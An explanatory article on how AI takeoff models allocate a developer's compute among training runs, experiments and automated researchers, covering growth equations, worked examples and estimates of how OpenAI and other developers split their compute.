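# How AI takeoff models divide compute among training, experiments and automated researchers

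## What competes for an AI developer's compute

AI takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the AI research. They are adapted from growth economics, in which research produces new technology, usually with more effort needed for each advance. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early model based on compute, which means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. Researchers have used several later models, which cover only AI research, to study whether better software alone could make progress keep accelerating.

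An AI developer's compute stock is all the AI chips it can use at a given time. Forecasters often measure it in H100-equivalents, which are multiples of the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. The developer can use its limited stock for a larger training run, more experiments, or more AI systems that do research, but a chip assigned to one of these is unavailable for the other two until the job ends.

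### What each use buys

Training compute is the compute a developer uses for the runs that produce its main models. It produces a more capable model, but only after a delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that runs can take three months or more. Once the run ends, the new model can do research too, so training compute raises the quality of all the AI labour the developer uses afterwards.

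Developers use experiment compute to test research ideas. A successful test shows how to get the same capability from less computation, so the next training run can achieve more with the same compute, and the resulting models usually take less compute to run. But a larger training run can increase the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a version of their model in which research depends on how many tests a developer can run near the size of its best models. A developer that uses 40 units of compute for training and 20 for experiments could run half of one full-size test, or 500 tests at a thousandth of the size if small tests are a reliable guide to large ones. If the training run doubled and experiment compute stayed the same, both numbers would halve.

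An AI developer can also use compute to run automated researchers, which are AI systems that do research tasks a human researcher or engineer would otherwise do. This is called research inference compute, where inference means running a model after its training. The developer can choose between running many slow copies of a model and fewer fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that 1,000 hypothetical inference chips in 2027 could run about 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens (fragments of text) per second each, or about 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that extra training compute for AI-driven research could also go into fewer but smarter models instead of a larger population.

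Research inference is the newest of the three uses. Whitfill and Wu treat human staff as the only research labour up to 2024. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign of how much more useful AI has become in research. Adding automated researchers also increases demand for experiment compute, because they produce more ideas and code that need testing.

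Counting all compute in one unit slightly overstates how freely a developer can move it between uses. Large training runs need chips with fast connections between them, which a developer that rents from several suppliers may not have in one place. For running models, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) matters more than processing performance, and Dean switches to that measure when he estimates the number of automated researchers.

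### The borderline uses

Several uses of compute do not fit neatly under any of the three headings. One is generating synthetic data, which is text or worked solutions that a model produces for use as training data. This is inference done for the purpose of training. Dean lists it in a separate row. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts it under research and development, outside the final training run.

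Before a big training run, developers test the recipe on smaller ones, often called "derisking runs". Although these runs train models, they belong with experiments, because developers do them to learn what works and don't release the resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending also treats only the runs that produced released models as training. The choice matters because, on that definition, final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

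Monitoring uses one model to read the inputs and outputs of others. Dean's rule of thumb is that the monitor takes a tenth as much compute to run as the models it monitors and reads about half of their traffic, so monitoring uses about a twentieth of their compute. A developer using 20 units of compute for automated researchers would then need one more unit to monitor them, and this amount grows with the automated workforce. Developers have more choice over how much compute to give safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a lab's compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which includes both training runs and experiments. Any compute given to safety research is taken from customers or capability research.

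Serving customers is the largest complication, because it takes compute away from training, experiments and automated researchers but also pays for them. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and the chips improve the models, though this loop is slower than the one through software. In a companion post to his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggested that a lab might hold back from deploying its best systems if it thought it could use them to automate its own research. Whitfill and Wu leave out customers by assuming that all inference compute goes to research. They add that this assumption can be relaxed by increasing the compute each automated researcher needs. If half of the inference compute serves customers, each researcher in effect needs twice as much.

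### Effective compute

Training compute alone does not determine how capable a model is, because methods improve. Software efficiency, written $A$, is how much capability a unit of training compute yields relative to a base year. Multiply it by training compute, $T$, and the result is effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times T$$

In Davidson's example, one calculation spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic text-prediction score fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In these models, doubling software efficiency ($A$) is worth as much as doubling training compute ($T$). A developer with 40 units of compute in training can therefore reach the equivalent of 80 without more chips if its researchers double software efficiency.

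Usage varies slightly. Whitfill and Wu also apply the term to inference, where better software lets the same chips run more copies. They use the same $A$ for this, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lets research output per unit of inference compute improve at its own rate.

The multiplication assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, which may be false. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that past algorithmic progress was faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate the possible consequences with an extreme case in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$. With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing. A developer in this case could not keep diverting compute from training to research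 for very long, because new methods would stop helping without larger training runs. They add that the pattern may reflect what researchers were looking for while training runs kept growing. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of compute might look for other kinds of improvement.

### The law of motion for software

How fast does $A$ rise? Most of the models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. In Tadepalli's notation it reads

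$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the amount by which software efficiency rises per unit of time, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. $R$ is research effort, the combined input of labour and experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another, so that twice the effort brings less than twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli's examples of ideas that the field can use only once are the removal of duplicated text from training data and the correction of the balance between model size and quantity of data. (Whitfill and Wu write $\phi$ where Tadepalli has $1-\beta$.)

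Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The growth rate of software efficiency rises with research effort and falls as software improves. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, for example, doubling research effort raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, while doubling software efficiency cuts it by 29 per cent. Effort then has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

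Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They treat the figure for research effort as an assumption, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how research budgets are divided among staff, experiments and inference. Those inputs have grown at different rates, so the growth of research effort, $R$, depends on how each is weighted. Uncertainty about how compute is divided therefore affects estimates of how hard ideas are to find, even before anyone uses the equation to forecast.

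### Combining labour and experiments

Research effort needs a formula of its own. Labour, $L$, comes from people and from chips, and Whitfill and Wu write it as

$$L = H + \frac{AK}{c}$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K$ is research inference compute and $c$ is the compute that one automated researcher needs at the base-year level of software. The feedback is visible in this line: when $A$ rises, the same $K$ runs more researchers. The formula applies once AI systems can fully replace human researchers, which is a strong premise.

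To combine labour with experiment compute, $E$, they use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, CES for short:

$$R = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments count relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one can replace the other. They are complements if $\sigma$ is below 1, so a shortage of either limits research effort, and substitutes if it is above 1. At 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $R = E^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$, in which a given percentage increase in labour raises research effort by a fixed percentage, whatever the starting amounts of labour and experiments.

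Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.5 and that experiments, labour and research effort all start at 1. Experiment compute stays fixed while the labour force grows.

| Case | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Complements ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Cobb-Douglas ($\sigma = 1$) | 3.16 | 10 |
| Substitutes ($\sigma = 2$) | 4.33 | 30.25 |

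For a tenfold increase, the three cases differ by a factor of little more than two, but for a hundredfold increase they differ far more. In the complements case, research effort stays below 2 however many automated researchers the developer runs, so at that point more research inference would add almost nothing.

Better thinking can replace some experiments, because a careful researcher picks more promising ideas and learns more from small tests. But an idea about training large models must eventually be tested on a large model. Whitfill and Wu used data on four developers to estimate $\sigma$, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for experiment compute. They got opposite answers depending on whether they counted raw experiment compute or the number of near-frontier tests. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows the right form of the function that combines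 labor and compute. In Tadepalli's model, $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and experiment compute is not included, so its values are not directly comparable with Whitfill and Wu's.

### Fixed shares and optimal shares

A modeller still has to decide how to divide the 100 units. Under a fixed-share rule, the modeller sets each use's share in advance, either as a constant or along a set path. Dean projects that experiments will rise from 4 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 35 per cent at the end of 2027, and he calls that part of his forecast a best guess. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) puts training at 30 per cent at the end of 2027, because 20 per cent would imply an aggressive view of automation. Fixed shares are easy to inspect and change, but they do not respond to anything that happens in the model. If experiments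 turn out to be the bottleneck, the modelled developer keeps the same split.

An optimal rule chooses the shares that maximise a stated goal, which differs between models. Tadepalli's developer assigns people and inference compute to tasks to maximise research output at each moment. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economy-wide model of automation, a social planner (an imagined decision-maker for the whole economy) splits effective compute between training and inference over time. Whitfill and Wu separate the developer's static problem of finding the cheapest mix of staff and experiments for a given amount of research effort from its dynamic problem of deciding how much training, inference and research effort to buy. They use only the static problem for their estimate.

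A claim that some division of compute is optimal is therefore meaningless without a stated goal and date. Suppose the developer with 100 units now has two quarters. For illustration, assume that one quarter of research on all its chips triples software efficiency, which starts at 1, and that one quarter of training on all its chips counts as a run of 100 units. If the goal is the most capable model at the end of the first quarter, the developer should train immediately, which gives 100 units of effective compute. If the goal is the most capable model at the end of the second quarter, it should do research first and then train, which gives 300 units, compared with 200 from training for both quarters. If the goal is the best software at the end of the second quarter, it should spend both quarters on research. Software efficiency would then rise as much as ninefold, or less if ideas get harder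 to find, but the company would have no new model to sell.

An optimal rule also assumes that the developer knows its own $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which outside researchers have struggled to estimate. The optimisation usually covers only some of the uses of compute, and Tadepalli leaves a choice among all of them to future research.

### Why models hold the stock fixed

In the worked example, the compute stock stays at 100 units. Models of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software, also hold compute fixed by design. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except the quality of algorithms constant because they are interested in the short run. Tadepalli's reason is that compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over such short periods.

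The physical facts mostly support them. A developer can use better software almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues observe that better hardware has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build a new cutting-edge chip factory. Similarly, in GATE's equations, a gain in software efficiency applies to every existing chip, while a gain in hardware efficiency applies only to new ones.

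The assumption of a fixed stock of compute is weaker for one company than for the world. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent modest numbers of chips with almost no lead time, and much larger deals now take place too. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX rents out data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and that OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The assumption therefore describes a leading developer poorly over a whole year, but it is reasonable over a few months, and it isolates what software progress can do without more chips. Even with a fixed stock, a developer can change how it divides its chips among uses. Epoch AI expected that labs could keep expanding their training runs for a year or two after growth in the stock slowed by giving training a larger fraction of their chips, which would leave fewer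 for everything else.

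## How developers divide their compute now

AI developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so modellers who need a starting split have to work from leaked accounts, stock-market filings and outside estimates. OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its payments to cloud companies cover almost all the compute it used. According to The Information and The New York Times, it spent 3 billion dollars on training compute and 1.8 billion on inference. The accounts also showed 1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which puts the research compute OpenAI bought in 2024 at 2 billion and the total at 6.8 billion.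 Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into 5 billion dollars of research and development (R&D) compute.

It then estimated the cost of the final training runs by adding up estimates for individual models. It counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a model usually comes out some months after its training. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the size of the chip cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price (1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour). For the other models, it estimated the number of calculations and converted that into dollars. Some of the ranges are very wide, and the high estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, is 100 times the low one. The total for all final runs was about 500 million dollars,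 a tenth of the spending on R&D compute.

The main result holds even if these inputs are quite far off. The GPT-4.5 run would have cost about $1.2 billion if every input were at the top of its range, which is still less than a quarter of R&D compute. The accounting assumption matters even less. Spreading the research cost over three years instead of two would raise R&D compute to $6 billion and lower the share spent on final runs to about 8 per cent.

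The spending totals are less reliable because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked them against revenue. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion and reportedly made a large loss, which fits compute spending of about $6 billion. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

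Cunningham and colleagues summarise the estimate as 10 per cent of R&D compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. The 90 per cent figure is better read as an upper limit on experiments, because Epoch AI found it by subtraction. The remainder includes compute used to generate synthetic data, and would also include any that OpenAI's researchers used to run AI systems for their own work. It would also include any full-size run that was meant to produce a main model but disappointed its developers and was never released.

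The 90 per cent is a share of compute, not of the whole research budget, which also pays for staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If salaries also took a third of the entire research budget and compute took the rest, 90 per cent of the compute would be 60 per cent of the budget.

### Checks at other developers

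OpenAI's figures for a single year could easily be unusual. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the same method as for OpenAI to compare those totals with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

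| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost about $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 per cent, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosure covers only the fees it paid to outside suppliers. Any research on its own hardware would add to R&D compute and probably lower the share going to final runs.

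Denain and Wu had reason to expect higher shares at both companies, because a developer behind the frontier can learn from published work, rumours and the outputs of leading models, and so should need fewer experiments for each training run. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds. If it does, OpenAI's split may not apply to a developer that is catching up, and a leader's split might change if it fell behind.

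According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2026 study by Jacob Morrison, Noah Smith and Emma Strubell found similar ratios in the energy used to develop OLMo 3, a family of openly published language models. This extends the finding to a developer with quite different aims from the three companies.

The company figures all measure spending, which is a reasonable guide to how a developer divides its chips if it pays about the same for each chip-hour, but a poorer guide to how many calculations go to each use. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, while engineers work hard to keep final runs at full speed. If, hypothetically, final runs got twice as many calculations out of each chip-hour, final runs that took 10 per cent of spending would perform about 18 per cent of the calculations.

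### Why modellers' starting values disagree

Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, allot about 40 per cent of compute to training in 2024 and compare this with 90 per cent in GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy. OpenAI's accounts help to show how much of this gap is a real disagreement about how developers use compute, because the same spending gives very different training shares depending on how training is defined.

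| What counts as training at OpenAI in 2024 | Spending | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 10% | 7% |
| Whatever OpenAI labelled "training" | $3 billion | 60% | 44% |
| All R&D compute | $5 billion | 100% | 74% |

Kumar and Manning's 40 per cent is close to the 44 per cent in the second row. GATE divides compute only between training and inference, so the nearest comparison for its 90 per cent is the 74 per cent in the third row. These two rows are 30 percentage points apart, so on this reading, 30 of the 50 points between the models come from differences in what their figures include.

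The rest is a disagreement about how much compute goes to running models. GATE allocates 10 per cent to inference, whereas OpenAI spent about 26 per cent on it in 2024, not counting Microsoft's share, which would widen the gap. Part of the gap may come from scope, since GATE describes an economy and OpenAI is one company. But an economy-wide count should include more inference by outside firms, which makes GATE's 90 per cent for training harder to defend.

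A similar problem affects experiments. Dean starts them at 4 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2024. Epoch AI's total for R&D, minus final training runs, is 66 per cent of all compute, and OpenAI's "research" category alone is 29 per cent. Dean counts synthetic data separately and may be treating most trial runs as training. If he isn't treating them that way, his starting value for experiments is much too low.

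A modeller can avoid most of this confusion by choosing the definition of training compute that matches the equation. If the term means the compute used to train a released model, the 7 per cent figure is the relevant one. But a takeoff model with only two uses of compute has to count experiments under one of them, and counting them as training makes the compute used to train the resulting AI models look more than ten times larger than it was.

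### What changed after 2024

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from roughly three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, with inference taking the other half. It also estimates that OpenAI's total stock grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Applying each year's split to its year-end stock suggests that R&D compute still tripled, from about 285,000 H100-equivalents to 870,000.

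Epoch AI has estimated the total compute of four other leading developers but has not published a comparable breakdown by use. The totals are also uncertain. Google DeepMind may have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of its business.

There is some evidence on how quickly a developer can change its split. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and allowed work on it only in more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happened to its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those allocated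 to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. (These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in question.)

So researchers found other uses for most of the freed compute within days. This partly supports takeoff models that assume a developer can reassign its chips freely. But the chips moved from training and experiments on one model to the same work on others, which is easier than moving them from a large training run to thousands of automated researchers.

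### Compute for automated researchers

None of these breakdowns lists research inference separately. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the existing evidence on each input to AI research and wrote "No data available" for the share of R&D spending that goes to running automated researchers. In their own calculation, they assume this share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

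The most direct clue comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a post announcing that model, which says that internal coding inference rose 100-fold as a share of research compute. OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. The final share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the starting share was at most 1 per cent. The rise could have been from 0.01 to 1 per cent, in which case automated researchers would still use a negligible part of research compute, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, in which case they would be its largest use.

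OpenAI added that its internal use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew about 22-fold in tokens, much less than 100-fold. The token count may include teams such as sales and marketing, where usage could have grown more slowly, or researchers may have switched to models that need more compute per token. Either way, growth in tokens doesn't reliably show how much the compute share grew.

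By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The Russian technology site iXBT reports an increase from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and says that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

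It is tempting to turn these counts into a share of compute, but they lack two of the three numbers needed. The compute that research agents use is

$$K = N \times s \times f$$

where $K$ is research inference compute per second, $N$ is the number of agents running, $s$ is the number of tokens each one processes per second, and $f$ is the number of calculations per token. The last term depends on the size of the model, at roughly two calculations for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses to process a token.

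The share of chips needed to run 10,000 agents depends on the model's size and speed. Suppose an H100 delivers $10^{14}$ useful calculations per second. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each agent runs at 50 tokens per second, the agents need 1,000 chips, or 0.06 per cent of a stock of 1.74 million. If the model is ten times as large and each agent runs at 200 tokens per second, they need 40,000 chips, or 2.3 per cent.

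Even this understates the effect of speed, because chips work less efficiently when they serve a few fast copies instead of many slow ones, as in Dean's example. Running time is also a flawed measure because an agent that waits an hour for a test to finish may add an hour to the count while using almost no inference compute.

Agent-workdays are no better as a measure of labour, the $L$ in the equation for research effort, because three days of agent time do not add three days of a researcher's work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that agents succeeded on their own in 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35 per cent of four- to eight-hour tasks. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models.

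Spending is a somewhat better guide to compute use than agent counts, because prices reflect the size of the model and the number of tokens. At list prices for outside customers, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The mean was therefore at least $3,260, since the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 and the next four-tenths each used at least $2,400.

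If, for illustration, OpenAI has 1,000 researchers who each work 250 days a year, their agents would cost at least $0.8 billion a year at list prices. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 goes to R&D, agents would account for about 3 per cent of R&D compute spending, or about 10 per cent with 3,000 researchers. List prices include a profit margin, so the agents' share of chips could be smaller, but the heaviest users could make it considerably larger. This rough estimate suggests that research inference was no longer negligible by late 2026 and probably still took less compute than experiments did.

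OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If agents really use only a few per cent of R&D compute, staff value them far more than the compute they run on. But the question was about losing all the agents, whereas the best division of compute depends on how much one more chip would add in each use. The first agents a team gets are likely to be worth much more than the last, so the answers don't show that OpenAI should move more chips to agents.

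## Models that set the shares in advance

The simplest way to divide compute in a takeoff model is to choose the shares by hand. Davidson did this in 2023 for the world's stock of AI chips, and AI 2027 did it in 2025 for a single leading developer. Two simpler models, one by METR and one by Forethought, have no explicit shares, but their equations hold only if the shares stay constant.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

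Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the report on takeoff speeds that he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It covers the world economy, so a share in this model is a fraction of all the world's AI compute. Automation depends on the effective compute of the largest training run, which he breaks into four factors:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times h \times G \times s$$

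Here $A$ is software efficiency, $h$ is the number of calculations a dollar buys, $G$ is world spending on AI compute, and $s$ is the fraction of that spending that goes to the largest run.

The path of $s$ is an assumption. Davidson estimated in 2023 that $s$ could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that by 2030 it would have room to rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The fastest growth starts at "wake up", his term for when investors recognise what AI could do for the economy. In the model this happens once AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Within a few years $s$ reaches its cap, with the largest run using about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute. After that, spending on the run can grow only as fast as world spending on AI compute, which doubles about every three years. The run's cost is separately capped at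 about 1 per cent of world GDP.

Davidson says $s$ grows about threefold a year after wake-up, but also gives a continuous growth rate of 72 per cent, which is only about twofold a year. The threefold figure is closer to the growth of total spending on the run, which is about 2.6-fold a year once the 22 per cent growth in world spending is included.

This path strongly affects the speed of takeoff. Without AI automation, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while $s$ is rising and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one that can do 20 per cent of them. Crossing that gap would take about eight years on human investment alone, but a 100-fold gap would take only two or three, because a rising $s$ would cover much of it. Most of his simulations in which takeoff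 lasts less than a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to raise $s$. Some of the fast takeoffs therefore come from an assumed one-off change in how the world uses its chips.

He also sets a path for research inference. The share of the world's compute that runs AI systems doing software research rises quickly after wake-up and stops at about 20 per cent. These systems take over research tasks one by one, and people move at once to the tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI automates half the tasks, there are twice as many people for each remaining task, so output at least doubles. Adding more AI systems raises it further, up to a limit of eightfold at Davidson's best guess for how badly the unautomated tasks hold back the rest. (That guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.67.)

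In the software equation, compute for experiments plays the role that machines and equipment play in the rest of the model. Neither people nor AI systems can do the work of this physical capital, so a shortage of it limits output even when labour is unlimited. For hardware research, Davidson made what he called a "wild guess" that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would raise progress about 100-fold. A shortage of compute for experiments can limit software research in the same way.

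The 20 per cent cap on research inference probably matters much less than the path of $s$. On Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AI systems by the time it had trained the first one, compared with tens of thousands of people working on software for leading AI systems. The cap would allow 2 trillion of those systems to do research, and halving it would still allow 1 trillion. He found that a lack of compute to run AI systems rarely held back automation. But if human-level AI takes relatively little compute to train, it would arrive when chips are scarcer. There may then be too few to run many copies, and the cap could slow research noticeably.

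### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model*. The model follows one leading developer, whose compute and staff grow along paths the modellers chose, from the automation of coding to an AI that matches the best human researchers, and then to superintelligence. The group's earlier timelines model counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding experiment compute pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year.

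The announcement also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, summarised the equations after talking to two members of the team. The model divides the developer's compute in fixed percentages among training, experiments and automated coders, so when total compute doubles, the amount for each use doubles too.

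**Coding labour.** The model splits coding into a continuous range of tasks. The fraction that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. For each task $i$, coding labour is

$$G_i = H_i + \eta_i K_i$$

where $H_i$ is human labour, $K_i$ is the compute that runs automated coders on that task, and $\eta_i$ is how much labour a unit of this compute provides. The last term is zero until effective compute reaches the level at which AI can do the task. It then rises as a power of effective compute, so newer models get more coding done on the same chips.

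Total coding labour, $L$, is a CES function of the labour on all the tasks. Its exponent is −2, which gives an elasticity of substitution of one-third, so extra labour on one task is a poor substitute for labour on another. If half the tasks got ten times as much labour and the other half got no more, $L$ would rise by only about 40 per cent.

The developer cannot change the total compute for automated coders, but it divides that compute and its human coders among tasks to maximise coding labour. The developer in Tadepalli's model makes the same kind of choice. In practice, people end up on the tasks that AI does badly or not at all.

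**Experiments.** Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, $E$, to give what the team calls experiment throughput, $X$:

$$X = \left(\alpha \left(E^{0.65}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\left(L^{0.5}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -0.155$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much experiment compute counts relative to coding. The exponent of 0.5 means that four times as many coders working in parallel do only twice as much useful work. Experiment compute has an exponent of 0.65, so its returns diminish less sharply. The value of $\rho$ is a median estimate, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which makes coding and experiments weak complements.

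For illustration, suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that experiment compute, coding labour and throughput all start at 1.

| What grows | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding labour only | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Experiment compute only | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Both | 3.7 | 14 | 52 |

A thousand times as much coding labour multiplies throughput by only 4.5, because the penalty on parallel work and the shortage of experiments both limit the gain. Without the penalty, the same increase would multiply throughput by about 13. If the penalty remained but experiment compute also grew a thousandfold, throughput would be multiplied by 52. In this example, experiment compute also caps throughput at about 87 times the starting level, however much coding labour the developer adds.

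The team is very unsure where that ceiling lies. Kwa lists the team's 90 per cent range for the rate of research progress with unlimited coding labour as 2 to 201. If the ceiling is 2 and $\rho$ stays the same, a thousand times as much coding labour would raise throughput by only about 30 per cent.

**Research taste.** Throughput measures how much experimental work the developer gets done. The value of that work also depends on research taste, which means skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Research effort is taste, $Q$, multiplied by throughput, and it enters the usual law of motion for software:

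$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta}\, Q X$$

A median human researcher has a research taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI taste rises as a power of effective compute. AI replaces human researchers as it becomes better than them, and the developer's overall taste is the average of those who remain. Overall taste improves slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

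Of the three shares, compute for automated coders affects only coding labour, and experiment compute affects only throughput. Training compute raises effective compute, $A \times T$, which determines how many coding tasks AI can do, how efficiently it does them and how good its taste is. A better model has better taste, which improves every experiment even when more coding would add little. But the equations leave out the compute needed to run an AI with good taste. If a developer wanted its AI researchers to think for a long time about each experiment, none of the three shares would include the chips for that.

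Fixed shares also affect the speed of progress in a different way from whether it accelerates. Suppose that taste doubles $m$ times for every doubling of effective compute, and that coding labour and all compute stay constant. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

$$T^{m} A^{m-\beta}$$

Progress speeds up by itself if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, which the team calls a taste-only singularity. A larger training share raises $T$ and speeds up progress at every point, but does not change whether $m$ exceeds $\beta$. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, a taste-only singularity occurs in 38 per cent of simulations. At the median, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last.

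In the announcement, the team defines an Automated Coder as an AI that could replace the developer's whole human coding staff while using 5 per cent of the developer's compute. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents. The 5 per cent sets how efficient the AI has to be to pass the milestone, and is not evidence that the model gives automated coders that share every year.

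According to the AI Futures Project, better coding automation matters less and less late in takeoff because experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. Its model leaves out the possibility that a developer with plentiful AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips. The model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year. Lifland raises this to 30 per cent, mainly because of this possible switch and the automation of hardware research and production and of the wider economy.

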